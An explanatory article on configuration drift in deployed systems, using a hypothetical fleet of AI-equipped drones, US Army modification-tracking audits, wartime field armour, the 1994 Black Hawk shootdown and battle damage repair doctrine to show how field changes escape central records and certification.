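# Configuration drift in deployed autonomous systems: field modification, certification and the verification of changed AI

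## What is configuration drift?

Configuration drift is the growing difference between a system's recorded configuration and its actual one, or among units that should be identical. The term comes from computer administration, where servers that started out the same became different as staff fixed and adjusted them one at a time. The problem is older than the term and occurs in missiles as well as software. It matters most for systems that have been tested and approved, because the test results may not hold after a crew alters the system.

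A *configuration* is the complete set of parts, software, settings and data that make up a system at a given time. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), written for US federal agencies, also includes the way the components connect, so two systems with the same parts but different wiring have different configurations. A *baseline* is the approved and recorded configuration that people judge later changes against. Under the guide, people must have formally reviewed and agreed on it at a particular time, and may change it only through a change-control procedure. The settings a machine has on delivery are therefore not a baseline until somebody with authority has reviewed and accepted them.

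*Certification* is a formal finding that a stated configuration meets stated requirements for a stated use. The *central authority* is the body that approved the baseline and is responsible for it, such as an airworthiness authority, a military programme office or the developer of an AI model. If the configuration changes, the system may still meet the requirements, but nobody has shown that it does.

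### A fleet of 1,000 drones

Suppose an army buys 1,000 small drones of one type. Each carries a camera and a target-recognition model, a neural network that runs on the drone's computer and marks objects such as vehicles in the picture. The army's programme office tests one version, records it as the baseline and certifies it only for finding military vehicles in daylight for a human operator. The drones then go to units, which begin to change them. A *field modification* is a change that users or local maintainers make after a system enters service.

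| Part of the configuration | What it is | A possible field modification |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Body, motors, propellers, battery | A heavier battery for longer flights |
| Radio | The link to the operator | A module on another frequency, to escape jamming |
| Firmware | Low-level software that runs the flight controller and other hardware | A patch that keeps the drone flying without satellite navigation |
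| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the neural network behaves | Fine-tuning (further training) on pictures from the local front |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the original file | An add-on for snow-covered ground |
| Quantisation | Storage of the weights at lower numerical precision | A compressed copy that fits a cheaper processor |
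| Thresholds | Cut-off scores above which the software reports a detection | A lower cut-off, so that fainter targets appear |
| Prompts | Written instructions, for models that accept them | A new entry in the list of objects to look for |

A mechanic can see that the drone has a different battery, and perhaps a different antenna. Most other changes don't alter how the drone looks. A threshold, for example, may be a single number in a settings file.

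If the units can choose among ten optional changes, each of which a drone either has or lacks, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible configurations, more than the number of drones. Every drone in the fleet could differ from every other, and the certificate would describe only one of the possible configurations. A real fleet would probably show fewer configurations, since units copy what works and some changes come together (a new radio often needs new firmware). But ten yes-or-no options is also a modest assumption, because a threshold can take many values, and two units that both fine-tune the model will use different pictures and end up with different weights.

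### One change, four functions

Configuration management is the practice of keeping a system and its record in agreement. *A Guide to Understanding Configuration Management in Trusted Systems*, which concerns computers that hold sensitive or classified information, describes the aim of configuration management as ensuring that the system in operation is the correct one. NASA's *Configuration Management* and the Defense Standardization Program in the United States both divide the work into five elements: planning, identification, control, status accounting and audit (which NASA calls verification).

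A drone crew might notice that the model misses vehicles under camouflage nets, and want to lower the detection threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 so that less certain detections reach the operator's screen. The screen would then show more hidden vehicles, but also more tractors and sheds mistaken for them.

**Identification** has to happen before anyone proposes the change. The programme office decides which parts of the drone to track, called *configuration items*, gives each a unique identifier and files the documents that describe it. If the settings file is a configuration item with its own version number, the threshold has an approved value and 0.60 is a departure from it. If the office tracks only "target-recognition software, version 3", the crew can change the threshold and the drone will still match its record.

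Tracking every component separately creates extra work. *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect* (Bashaw and Gardella, 1967) describes how a US Air Force division applied the service's configuration manual. One programme tracked its equipment down to individual "black boxes", which produced 115 separate items. Each needed a specification that staff had to review, correct and approve, and most needed their own series of design reviews and inspections. The paperwork overwhelmed the small project office, which found some relief by grouping boxes into a "design package" and treating the package as one item.

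**Control** is the process by which people propose, assess and then approve or refuse a change to the baseline. The crew's request becomes an engineering change proposal. *Configuration Control (1988)*, a US military standard, lists the steps that follow: submission to the government, review, a decision, incorporation of the change into the item and its documents, status accounting, a check that the change was made, and distribution of the revised documents. A configuration control board, a group of qualified people with authority over changes, usually makes the decision.

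The board needs to know how serious the change is. NASA classes a change as major if it significantly affects, for instance, safety or the baseline specification, or if it requires refitting products already delivered. A minor change corrects documents or processes and leaves products interchangeable. This change alters only one number in a file, but it is major because that number affects how often the drone marks a tractor as a military vehicle, and the drones are already with their units. A careful board would ask for trials at 0.60, including *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. It could then approve the change, refuse it or grant a waiver, which releases a project from a requirement without altering the baseline. A crew with a waiver could properly fly at 0.60 while the baseline stayed at 0.80.

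**Status accounting** means keeping a record of which configuration each unit actually has. The baseline changes on the day a change is approved, but updating the drones one by one takes weeks. A good record would show that drone 417 received the new threshold on 3 March, that drone 418 was in a workshop and still has the old one, and that drone 419 flies under a waiver. NASA also expects the record to include past configurations and to track every proposed change from start to implementation. If a drone marks the wrong object, investigators need that history to find out which threshold it had at the time.

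**Audit** compares the record with the actual system. NASA's software guidance distinguishes functional audits from physical ones, and includes checking that every item that belongs in the baseline is present in the correct version. In a physical audit, an inspector would open the settings file on drone 417 and read the threshold. A functional audit would check whether the drone, at 0.60, finds vehicles as well as the requirements demand. Without some such inspection, the records from the other functions can all look correct while the drone flies with a threshold of 0.45.

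Programmes vary in how strictly they must do all this. The US Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020) covers the whole life of a defence system, but nobody can cite it as a requirement.

### From missiles to servers

Configuration management took shape after American missile programmes of the 1950s lost track of their designs. *The USAF and the Culture of Innovation* describes how Bernard Schriever's missile organisation relied on an engineering firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct its contractors. The firm could issue binding technical directives, but its engineers sometimes preferred to persuade contractors in meetings and visits, so many design changes left no legal or contractual trace. During contract negotiations, procurement officers found that the official record of directives did not match what the contractors were designing. Large cost overruns came to light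 at the same time. A committee concluded in June 1956 that almost everyone had been "more interested in getting his work done fast than in observing regulations."

The missile organisation's remedy was to hold a contract meeting immediately after each technical meeting. By January 1957, it did this for all contracts involving technical direction. *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications* likewise traces configuration management to poorly documented changes in missile work, and dates the first Air Force manual on it to 1962. The records stopped matching the hardware because of changes made by designers working under a deadline, not by crews improvising near a front.

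The word "drift" came later, from people who ran large numbers of computers. Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, used "divergence" for live machines whose configuration was drifting away from a baseline, and thought that virtually all large organisations had the problem. As a quick check, they suggested asking how staff make a change on running machines, how the same change gets into the standard build for new machines, and how it reaches machines that were switched off at the time. Different answers to these questions suggest divergence.

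The exact phrase "configuration drift" was in use by July 2008, when another site linked to Microsoft's blog post *Configuration Drift*. The post's example is a server that must be serviced by someone who isn't allowed to log on. A colleague adds that person to the administrators' group "temporarily", or creates a new group that can log on, and either way the server no longer follows the organisation's policy. Hecht (2010), in *How to Eliminate Configuration Drift Risk*, applied the phrase to standby computers that should take over when the main ones fail. In one of his examples, the main machine has eight processors and 32 gigabytes of memory, while its standby has two processors, 8 gigabytes, an older operating system and no copy of an important piece of server software. Hecht headed a company whose business was detecting such gaps, which is a reason to discount his claim that drift is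 a leading cause of downtime, though the mismatch he describes is easy to recognise.

Administrators now tend to quote the definition from *Configuration Drift*, by the infrastructure engineer Kief Morris. Morris (2012) defines drift as running servers becoming more and more different over time, through manual ad hoc changes and "general entropy". A server can drift from its baseline or from its neighbours. Morris wrote that he had either coined the term or forgotten where he heard it, most likely from people at Puppet Labs, a maker of configuration tools. The Microsoft post makes it unlikely that he coined it.

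Later that year, Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, defined drift more narrowly in *Phoenix Server* (2012) as ad hoc changes to a system's configuration "that go unrecorded". His companion piece, *Snowflake Servers* (2012), attributes such changes to ordinary work such as patches, upgrades and small adjustments to make a machine run efficiently. The two definitions differ on changes that are recorded. If a drone unit logs every modification, its drones have not drifted in Fowler's sense, but they may have drifted far from the rest of the fleet in Morris's sense.

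Many teams now describe their servers in code, which a tool reads to build the machines. In a 2021 post on his site Infrastructure as Code, updated in 2025, Morris observed that "configuration drift" had come to mean something narrower, a mismatch between that code and the running infrastructure. Checking only for this mismatch can miss drift in the older sense. Teams often keep a separate copy of the code for each environment, fix something in one copy and never carry the fix to the others. Each environment then matches its own code but still differs from the other environments. In the drone fleet, each brigade might keep its own master settings file and pass a weekly check against it, even though no two brigades fly the same configuration.

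### Ways of losing track

Configuration drift differs from *data drift*, a machine-learning term for a change in the data that a model receives. When snow falls or the enemy paints its vehicles a new colour, the model makes more mistakes even though its weights and threshold have not changed. An audit would find nothing wrong, because every file on the drone still matches the baseline. The two are easy to confuse because both can leave old test results out of date. Data drift also often leads to configuration drift, since a crew that sees the model failing in snow has a good reason to load an unapproved adapter.

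Three kinds of configuration drift can leave a central authority unsure how its fleet is configured. In the simplest, nobody records the change. The crew edits the threshold and tells no one, much as the missile contractors changed designs after a conversation. Searching the records will not help, because the information exists only on the drone and in the crew's memory.

A change can also be recorded without being assessed. The crew enters "threshold 0.60" in the maintenance log, the log reaches the programme office, and nobody there checks how the new value affects the rate of false detections. The office knows the configuration but has no evidence of how the system behaves with it. Getting that evidence requires testing rather than more records, and how much testing to do depends on cost as well as safety. Bashaw and Gardella thought it uneconomic to repeat a full test programme for a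 system configured essentially like one already tested. They proposed a shorter set of acceptance tests, chosen in advance and validated during the original programme.

In the remaining failure, a change that the office has recorded, tested and approved reaches only part of the fleet. Perhaps 700 drones receive the new threshold while 300 are under repair, out of contact or carrying a locally edited file that the update cannot replace. Morris's book chapter, O'Reilly's *Patterns for Updating and Changing Servers*, requires a change to reach all relevant existing servers and every new one. Infrastructure as Code's *Models for updating servers* describes how practice falls short of this. Staff fix a problem on a few servers and not on the others, until the accumulated differences make automatic updates unreliable. Teams then become afraid to run the updates, and the servers drift further. *Automate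 Everything (2014)*, an engineer's account of building and operating a cloud service, calls it naive to expect automation to keep every machine correct from the first day.

The phrase "outside central oversight" covers local changes whether or not anyone permitted them. Some are authorised. For example, the drone's manual might let crews set the threshold anywhere between 0.55 and 0.85. Others break a rule that nobody enforces. Commanders may know that crews swap radios but say nothing because drones with the standard radio do not come back. Still others are forbidden and treated as such, for example loading weights from an unknown source against a direct order. Whether a change was permitted is also a poor guide to what the central authority knows about it. A unit may keep careful notes on its forbidden weights, while the programme office does not know which authorised threshold any given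 drone is using.

The remedy also depends on whether the change is forbidden, tolerated or authorised. Enforcement may stop a forbidden change, but it will probably fail against a tolerated one, or ground useful drones, unless the approved process can deliver a working radio in time. An office that authorises a range of settings is responsible for having evidence of how the model behaves across that range. If its trials used only a threshold of 0.80, it has permitted crews to fly at 0.55 without any evidence of what the model does there.

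## How have armies lost track of changes made in the field?

Armies have lost track of both ordered and forbidden changes to their equipment. In the mid-1990s, US Army headquarters could not tell which tanks, trucks and helicopters had received the modifications it had approved. Crews have also altered equipment on their own initiative, often because they thought the change would keep them alive.

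### Approved changes without a central record

A *modification work order* is the US Army's formal instruction to change equipment already in service. It normally comes with a kit containing the new components, nuts and bolts, any special tools, and instructions for fitting the new parts and disposing of the old ones. Some orders make small changes, such as adding better seat belts to the Humvee, the army's standard light truck. A larger one gave the Bradley, a tracked infantry carrier, a thermal viewer for the driver, a satellite-positioning receiver, a digital compass and a system meant to reduce casualties from friendly fire.

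The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, examined the army's work orders for modifying equipment between January 1996 and August 1997. According to GAO's *Army Equipment* (1997), the army received $5.1 billion for modifications in fiscal years 1995 to 1997, and the President had requested another $6.7 billion for 208 modifications over the following six years. The Apache attack helicopter alone had accumulated 95 approved work orders since it entered service in 1986.

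Headquarters had once followed this work through a central database. The Army Materiel Command, which looks after equipment the army has finished buying, built it to track both the installation and the funding of modifications. The army then stopped paying for the part that tracked installation, and cancelled the rest because the Department of Defense had not chosen it as a standard system for tracking funds.

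Over the same period, headquarters handed control of installation funding and authority over the configuration control boards to the *programme sponsors*, the offices that each manage one weapon or type of equipment. Under the Materiel Command, a board of technical and administrative staff had checked that each order was complete and followed army policy, including whether anyone had arranged to buy spare parts. After the change, the office that wanted a modification also ran the review of it.

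This decentralisation was deliberate, and the auditors at first thought it a good idea. GAO's *Modification Programs* (1988) assessed an army plan under which the most senior acquisition official would approve modifications above $25 million, a programme executive officer would approve those between $5 million and $25 million, and project managers would be responsible for anything cheaper. GAO believed that headquarters would see more of the expensive changes while project managers handled the cheap ones. In September 1990 the army replaced Army Regulation 750-10 with interim instructions, partly to decentralise the management of each order while keeping overall responsibility and oversight at headquarters.

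By 1997 headquarters was still responsible for modifications but lacked information about which ones had been made. Sponsors of costly systems such as the M1 tank, the Bradley and helicopters kept databases of which machines had been modified and how. For cheaper, more numerous and widely scattered equipment, such as M113 armoured carriers, trucks and radios, GAO found that sponsors made "very little or no attempt" to track the changes. To learn the configuration of a deployed mechanised division, officials would have to contact the sponsor of each type of equipment. Army auditors had warned in 1994 that the lack of a central system could affect readiness and the survival of troops.

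### What the maintainers could not know

Mechanics often did not know which modifications a vehicle should have or which it already had. For trucks and other low-value items, no central list recorded either. Field staff told GAO that the only way to find out was to inspect the vehicle and compare it with similar ones already in the unit. Comparing two trucks can show that they differ, but not which one is correct.

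Staff at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama had to inspect 32 National Guard trucks by eye because they had no other way to tell whether the trucks had received two authorised modifications. Kits for missing modifications were often no longer available once the main installation programme had ended. A maintenance chief at Fort Carson, Colorado, took over two helicopters that supposedly had every authorised modification. While preparing them for deployment, his team found that some modifications were missing, and a contractor had to install them before the helicopters could leave.

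A correct record could later become wrong. Maintainers at Fort Hood and Fort Carson described cases in which someone had replaced modified parts on an aircraft, such as the Huey utility helicopter, with the old type. Sometimes the unit did this intentionally, and sometimes the new part had broken and the stores had only the old one. In either case, the database still listed the aircraft as modified.

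Parts shortages caused much of the trouble. The supply system could take 18 to 24 months or more to provide replacements for a new component, and sponsors often had not bought an initial stock to cover the gap. Fifteen months into an improvement of the Apache's fuel system, the depot supply system still lacked at least four major components, so mechanics took parts from five kits intended for other Apaches. Units also made parts locally or bought them directly from contractors. These solutions kept aircraft flying, but taking parts from a kit delayed the modification of another aircraft.

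Manuals also lagged behind changes to the hardware. In July 1996, mechanics at Fort Campbell modified the Apache's fuel system but did not receive the revised parts manual. The aircraft was later grounded, and the team spent many hours looking for the fault because the old manual did not show the new fuel transfer valve. The hardware matched what headquarters had approved, but the documentation was out of date.

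GAO had strong evidence of how the system failed, but not of how often. The auditors relied heavily on interviews and visits to a handful of sites. They also reviewed 73 work orders, chosen by judgement because the army had no complete list to sample from. They could not identify many of the major components in those orders or follow them consistently through the supply records. As a result, nobody knows what share of the army's vehicles differed from their records in 1997. The Department of Defense nevertheless agreed with the findings.

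### The army restores its controls

The army built a new database, the Modification Management Information System, and entered all new work orders in it from July 1998. In September 2000 it issued a revised Army Regulation 750-10. According to GAO's follow-up, the regulation re-established a configuration control board and tied approval of work orders to the funding cycle, so sponsors had to get an order validated and coordinated to receive money for it. It also required sponsors to order spare parts along with the kits and to update technical information. GAO marked all its recommendations as implemented. That finding covers the existence of the rules and the database, but GAO gave no figures on whether the entries matched the vehicles. It also didn't mention any effort to record modifications from earlier decades.

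The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists an October 2019 edition of the regulation that covers software modifications as well as hardware. Maintainers had told GAO in 1997 that tracking changes would become especially important as more of them involved software.

*Unauthorized Mods are a No-Go!* (2017), a notice in the army's maintenance magazine, PS Magazine, tells soldiers that nobody, including commanders, vendors and contractors, may modify equipment without an approved work order. After completing an order, the unit must enter it in the database. Unauthorized changes are therefore missing from the database, because a soldier who welds a bracket onto a truck without permission has no order to enter.

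### Extra armour on tanks

Much of the equipment that crews changed in the Second World War would have broken such a rule. American tank crews in Normandy piled sandbags or pieces of armour plate on the fronts of their Shermans. *The Far Shore in Normandy*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of its ordnance service, says they did this because they knew their armour could not withstand German guns, as the army had already discovered in North Africa. *Increased Protection on German Tanks* (1942), a US War Department intelligence report in *Tactical and Technical Trends*, describes German crews in North Africa also adding sandbags and spare track to their tanks.

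Whether the sandbags worked depended on the weapon. A high-velocity gun fires a solid shot that pierces armour by its speed and mass, and a layer of sand reduces neither by much. The Panzerfaust and Panzerschreck, German anti-tank weapons that a soldier could carry, used a hollow charge, which forms a thin jet of metal when it explodes. Where the charge explodes and what lies in the jet's path both affect the jet, so an outer layer had at least some chance of weakening it.

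Surviving accounts disagree about how well improvised armor protected Sherman tanks, and the better accounts are hard to check. Pitchline's *Up Armoring the M4 Sherman*, an incomplete copy of an article that draws on wartime field reports, calls the additions only marginally effective in general but more useful against hollow charges. The 14th Armored Division reported that sandbags had saved at least eight of its tanks from "bazooka fire", meaning hollow-charge rockets. Field reports also rated reinforced concrete above sandbags, particularly on the front plate. The Sherman Tank's *Armor yeah the Sherman had it*, a page by enthusiasts, refers to army tests in which sandbags did not help much, but it gives no figures and identifies no test report.

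These findings may be compatible, because a test with anti-tank shot could show almost no benefit while a division that mostly faced rockets saw a real one. But the figure of eight tanks has no comparison group. To know how much the sandbags helped, an investigator would need the number of hits on tanks with and without them, and the weapon type and angle of each hit. Crews who survived were also likely to credit the sandbags, and crews who died could not report that the sandbags had failed.

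The evidence on the effects of the added weight also conflicts. The 14th Armored Division reported no marked loss of performance in its heavier tanks. We Are The Mighty's *5 types of extra armor added to tanks during WWII*, a popular article, says sandbags put undue stress on the suspension and drivetrain. A crew would quickly notice a slower tank, but it might not connect a worn suspension unit months later with the sandbags. Neither account gives the figures that would settle this, such as how far tanks travelled between breakdowns with and without the added weight.

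General George Patton, who commanded the US Third Army, banned sandbags on its tanks. According to Scale Modelling Now, a hobby site that quotes his order, he had heavy armour plate fitted to newer Shermans that lacked it, and mechanics took some of the plate from wrecked tanks. The order replaced one field modification with another that had a specified purpose and a commander's authority. Sandbagging was also organised in the 14th Armored Division, where the maintenance battalion did the work, so the whole division could depart from the factory design fairly consistently.

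### The hedgerow cutter

In the same campaign, an improvised device spread from a unit workshop to most of an attacking force within about two weeks. Hedges on earth banks up to ten feet high enclosed the fields of Normandy. A tank that climbed a bank exposed its thin underside, so tanks had to wait for engineers to blow a gap. Sergeant Curtis Culin of a light tank unit proposed the best of several solutions, an iron fork with five prongs on the front of the tank. Lieutenant Steve Litton, a maintenance officer, made it from the steel obstacles that the Germans had planted off the beaches.

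Less than a week before a planned offensive, General Omar Bradley saw a demonstration of the cutters and ordered them for as many tanks as possible. His ordnance officer, Colonel John Medaris, gathered welders from several maintenance companies and sent transporters to collect obstacles from the beaches. Before the invasion, Medaris had ordered what supply agencies considered enormous amounts of welding rod, because he expected his companies to have to make things themselves. His men produced nearly 300 cutters in 48 hours. Bad weather delayed the attack by a week, and by then three out of five of the tanks due to take part had cutters.

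The cutter was easier to evaluate than sandbags because a demonstration could show whether it worked. Bradley could watch a tank go through a hedge that afternoon. The army also made the device centrally after seeing the prototype, so an ordnance officer had a good idea of what it was and how many existed. Still, two-fifths of the tanks in the attack had no cutter, and a commander planning a route across the fields would have needed to know which ones.

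### Scrap steel and armour kits on Humvees

American units faced a similar shortage of protection in Iraq from 2003. The army had bought most of its Humvees without armour because it meant to use them behind the front, but roadside bombs now made ordinary supply routes dangerous. Soldiers and local workshops welded steel plate to the doors and laid sandbags on the floors. In December 2004 Thomas Wilson, a soldier in the Tennessee National Guard, asked Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld at a public meeting in Kuwait why troops had to search landfills for scrap metal and damaged armoured glass.

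By then the army was shipping kits of steel doors and armoured glass, and buying more M1114s, Humvees with factory-built armour. It classified the armour in use as factory-built, kit or locally made, but two trucks in the locally made category could carry different steel in different places.

A basic Humvee weighed a little over 5,000 pounds empty, and an armoured M1114 weighed nearly 10,000. The manufacturer had given the M1114 a stronger chassis for the extra weight, but kits and scrap steel often went onto trucks without one. Extra weight lengthens the braking distance and wears out the suspension. Weight high on the body also raises the centre of gravity, which makes a truck more likely to roll over in a sharp turn. Heavy doors are then hard to open from inside the overturned vehicle.

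In 2006 the *Dayton Daily News*, an Ohio newspaper, analysed army accident records and found that about 70 percent of the soldiers killed in Humvee accidents in Iraq had died in rollovers. This is a reason for concern about the armour, but it doesn't prove the armour was to blame, because unarmoured Humvees also roll over and drivers in Iraq often drove fast to avoid attack. A fair comparison would need rollovers per mile for trucks with and without armour on similar roads.

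The most useful evidence on the benefits of added armour comes from *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013), in which the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan analysed military data. They found that replacing lightly armoured vehicles with moderately armoured ones reduced deaths in infantry units, but that moving up to the most heavily armoured trucks brought no appreciable further reduction. This supports the soldiers' belief that a thin-skinned truck was too dangerous. However, the study compares broad classes of vehicle and does not show how many lives scrap steel saved, or how far accidents offset those gains.

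### Practical drift and the 1994 shootdown

People can depart from central rules without changing any equipment. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, used the term *practical drift* for the slow movement of local practice away from written procedure as people adapt the rules to their work.

His case was an accident over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. American and allied aircraft were enforcing a no-fly zone to protect the Kurdish population. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Soviet-designed Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A US radar aircraft that was supposed to control air traffic in the area did not prevent the shootdown.

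Several local habits had to coincide. Written orders required fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters had regularly gone in earlier. Aircraft inside the zone were supposed to use a specific radio frequency and identification code. The helicopter crews kept using the frequency and code for flying outside it, so the fighter pilots neither heard them nor received the expected reply to their electronic query. Controllers on the radar aircraft had come to treat the helicopters as largely someone else's responsibility.

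In Snook's explanation, planners write rules for a situation in which every unit depends closely on the others. On most days, the units hardly affect one another, and some of the rules seem to waste time. Each unit adjusts its practice, nothing bad happens, and newcomers learn the adjusted version as the normal one. When the units later do depend on one another, each follows its own practice while assuming that the rest are following the original rules.

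This was drift in procedure more than in equipment, since unrecorded repairs had not changed the Black Hawks. The closest thing to configuration drift was the helicopters' identification code, a setting that was wrong for the zone. The fighters and helicopters also carried different versions of a jam-resistant radio, but that was because the two services had bought their radios separately.

The mechanism still helps explain why field modifications accumulate. A crew that alters its own vehicle sees whether it works, and usually it does. Problems appear later, when a depot orders parts for the standard version or another unit takes over the vehicle. However, Snook worked backwards from a disaster, which makes every earlier departure look ominous. Many units must have drifted in similar ways without an accident, and a single case cannot show how much the drift raised the risk.

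### Indiscipline or a response to slow approval?

People who see field modification as indiscipline have a serious argument. Soldiers can't judge from one vehicle what a change will do to a fleet. The rule PS Magazine explains also protects people outside the crew, such as the next driver of an overweight Humvee, who may not know how it behaves in a turn. Some units in GAO's evidence also removed approved parts deliberately, and the auditors recorded no shortage that would excuse those removals.

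Most of the changes that headquarters lost track of in the 1990s were ones it had ordered, and it lost track of them after giving up its own database and boards. Indiscipline explains little of what went wrong. When mechanics refitted an old part because the new one was out of stock, following orders more strictly would have grounded the aircraft, possibly for more than a year.

If crews modify equipment because the official route is too slow, they should be willing to use official equipment that arrives in time. The hedgerow cutter fits this, since commanders asked the army's workshops for devices and the workshops made them. Patton banned sandbags but also ordered steel plate, which suggests that he, too, expected crews to need an alternative. In Iraq the problem was supply more than permission. In the week of Wilson's question, the maker of the M1114's armour said it could raise production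 by up to 22 percent, so the delay was partly due to how much the army had ordered.

A reasonable decision by a crew can still be bad for the army. The crew gets extra protection or a working helicopter, but the decision can create problems for the depot that must inspect the vehicle, the unit whose kit is missing parts, and later drivers. Crews can also be wrong about the benefit, as some probably were about sandbags. Faster approval would reduce the number of unofficial changes but would not by itself show whether the changes worked. Armour is also much harder to test quickly than a hedge cutter.

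The record therefore supports the claim about slow approval better than the claim about indiscipline, if "approval" includes parts, manuals and kits. It gives less support to leaving crews alone, because the staff at Anniston needed a list of what the 32 trucks carried, and only the units that had owned the trucks could have kept one. A crew that expects punishment for a modification has a good reason to leave it off the list.

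## How does battle damage repair keep a temporary fix temporary?

The US Army's ban on unapproved modifications has a standing exception for equipment that breaks down or takes damage in battle. *Battle damage assessment and repair* (BDAR) lets a crew depart from the approved configuration on the spot, as long as a commander accepts the risk and somebody restores the standard configuration later. An *expedient repair* is a non-standard repair that restores enough function for a mission and that the unit intends to replace afterwards. For example, a crew might join two wires to bypass a broken switch, or plug a leaking oil pan with a wooden peg.

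*Ground Equipment Battle Damage Assessment, Repair, and Recovery* (2025), the U.S. Army and Marine Corps doctrine for vehicles, cites the war in Ukraine as a reason to repair quickly, because drones soon find a stranded vehicle and attack it and the people working on it.

### From damage to a working vehicle

The crew assesses the damage first. After checking for dangers such as leaking fuel or a round in the gun, they inspect the vehicle, test the systems that still seem to work, and estimate the time, people and materials a repair would need. The vehicle commander reports the assessment to the platoon leader, who can send a maintenance team to verify it.

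The crew then decides whether the damage matters to the mission. If the vehicle can still shoot, move and communicate, and the fault poses no serious safety concern, they leave the repair until the operation is over.

If the damage does matter, a standard repair is the first choice if there is time and the parts are available. The U.S. Army's *Battlefield Damage Assessment and Repair for M113 Family* (1984), written for a tracked armoured carrier, lists the options for a damaged part. The crew can fit a good one from the stores or another vehicle, fit a substitute, or use one of the manual's expedient repairs.

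Qualified maintenance staff classify the risk of each expedient repair. Under the 2025 doctrine, plugging a tyre is low risk because it should cause no further harm. Topping up a radiator with too much water is medium risk because it may damage the engine but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Bypassing a safety switch so the engine can start in any gear is high risk. On an M1A2 tank, bypassing the switch that detects an open driver's hatch is extremely high risk, because the display will show the hatch as closed and the driver could die if the tank moves.

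The commander accepts the risk and authorises battle damage repairs, usually before the fighting starts, through standing procedures or an operation order that sets the permitted level of risk. During combat, the senior soldier present decides whether and when to use that permission.

After the repair, the crew ties a tag to the part that lists the damage, the type of repair, the date and who made the repair. If a system works only partly, a tag stating its limits goes where the driver and vehicle commander will see it. The crew also writes "BDAR" on the vehicle's inspection form and reports the repair to the unit's maintenance facility. The record gives the date to which the standard repair is deferred, and maintainers must reassess the expedient repair on a specific date if it is still in place.

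### Shortening the track of an M113

The 1984 manual includes a repair called *short-tracking*. An M113's track runs around a drive sprocket at the front, five road wheels, and an idler wheel at the back that holds it taut. If the idler's mounting is unusable, or the idler is damaged and there is no replacement, the crew can shorten the track and run it around the rearmost road wheel instead.

Two soldiers need two to three hours to shorten the track. They separate it between the fourth and fifth road wheels, then remove the idler, the track adjuster, the rear shock absorber and the mounts that would get in the way. They take out seven links, called shoes, pull the loose end up and over the fifth wheel, and reconnect the track. The last step is to record the repair and replace it using standard maintenance procedures as soon as practicable after the mission.

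The manual limits the carrier to 10 miles per hour on good ground. That figure is in the introduction to the procedure, but the entry under "Limitations" reads only "Degraded mobility", and a new driver would not know from that what speed to stay under.

The same manual shows how to bypass a faulty neutral safety switch, the part that prevents the engine from starting in gear. One soldier can do it in five minutes by connecting two wires. The manual states the limitation precisely, as "Engine will start while in gear". It also advises disconnecting the wires once the engine is running, so the crew can undo the bypass after each start instead of waiting for a workshop.

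### When an expedient repair is worth making

Lemire (1992), in *Battlefield Damage Assessment and Repair*, proposed a way to compare a quick partial repair with a slower complete one. Lemire, a US Army ordnance officer, calculated what she called combat operational availability:

availability = (hours in use × share of full capability) ÷ (hours in use + hours out of action)

In her example, 10 hours of fighting remain. A standard repair takes 6 hours and restores the vehicle fully, so its availability is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. An expedient repair takes 1 hour and restores 80% of capability, which gives (9 × 0.8) ÷ 10, or 72%. The expedient repair is the better choice if it restores more than about 44% of capability.

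The result depends on how long the vehicle must serve. If the fighting lasts *T* hours, the standard repair gives (*T* − 6) ÷ *T* and the expedient one gives 0.8(*T* − 1) ÷ *T*. These are equal when *T* is 26. In a longer battle, the crew would do better to make the standard repair at the start, because the expedient one leaves the vehicle a fifth below full capability for as long as it stays in place. The formula therefore also supports replacing an expedient repair promptly.

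The share of capability is hard to estimate because it depends on the mission. Lemire pointed out that poor steering may hardly matter to a tank defending a fixed position but could keep it out of an attack. The formula also leaves out damage that appears later. A vehicle with a bypassed fuel filter may run well for the whole battle and then need a new fuel system.

### Stricter limits for helicopters

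The U.S. Army's *Helicopter and Small Aircraft Battle Damage Assessment, Repair, and Recovery* (2021) distinguishes a normal repair, which meets every airworthiness requirement, from a battle damage repair, which takes less time and lets the aircraft fly for a limited period.

All aircrews learn to assess damage to their own aircraft. After a hit, they may land and inspect the aircraft, then continue the mission, fly to a collection point for repair, or decide that it is unsafe to fly. Experienced sergeants from the battalion's quality control section normally join the repair teams.

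Engineers have a larger role in repairing aircraft than vehicles, but combat reduces it. The army's Aviation and Missile Command typically decides what to do with a severely damaged aircraft, and the unit consults the fleet manager and liaison engineers. In large-scale combat, unit commanders and maintenance officers assess the aircraft and choose between normal and battle damage repair themselves. Rotenberger's *Engine and Wiring BDAR Experience and Continued Airworthiness Processes and Tools* identifies the Aviation Engineering Directorate as the airworthiness authority for all the army's aircraft. The central authority for the baseline may therefore not be involved in a combat repair until after the repaired aircraft has flown.

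A damaged helicopter can also make a one-time flight before anyone repairs it. *TM 1-1520-240-BD*, the battle damage manual for the Chinook transport helicopter, recommends this for reaching a better-equipped workshop or leaving a combat area. The flight avoids having to send another aircraft to recover the helicopter, or losing it if none is available. The maintenance officer or damage assessor decides whether to allow the flight, based on the overall situation and the helicopter's airworthiness.

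Some damaged aircraft return to normal service with their repairs deferred. *TM 55-1520-228-BD*, the manual for the OH-58 helicopter, advises an inspection after every flight for any aircraft with structural damage, repaired or not. The inspector looks for growing cracks and for new ones elsewhere, because an assessor working under pressure may have missed something.

Rules for vehicles and helicopters differ most outside combat:

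| Setting | Ground vehicles | Helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | The commander authorises repairs in advance, and the senior soldier present decides when to use them | Unit commanders and maintenance officers choose between normal and battle damage repair |
| Training | Operators may make low-risk repairs with the commander's approval; maintenance staff make medium- and high-risk ones | Soldiers may not regularly make battle damage repairs; a team can rehearse one and then do the normal repair |
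| Outside combat and training | Units may use non-standard repairs while waiting for parts | After major combat, units replace all battle damage repairs with normal ones, and higher authorities with engineering support decide on airworthiness |

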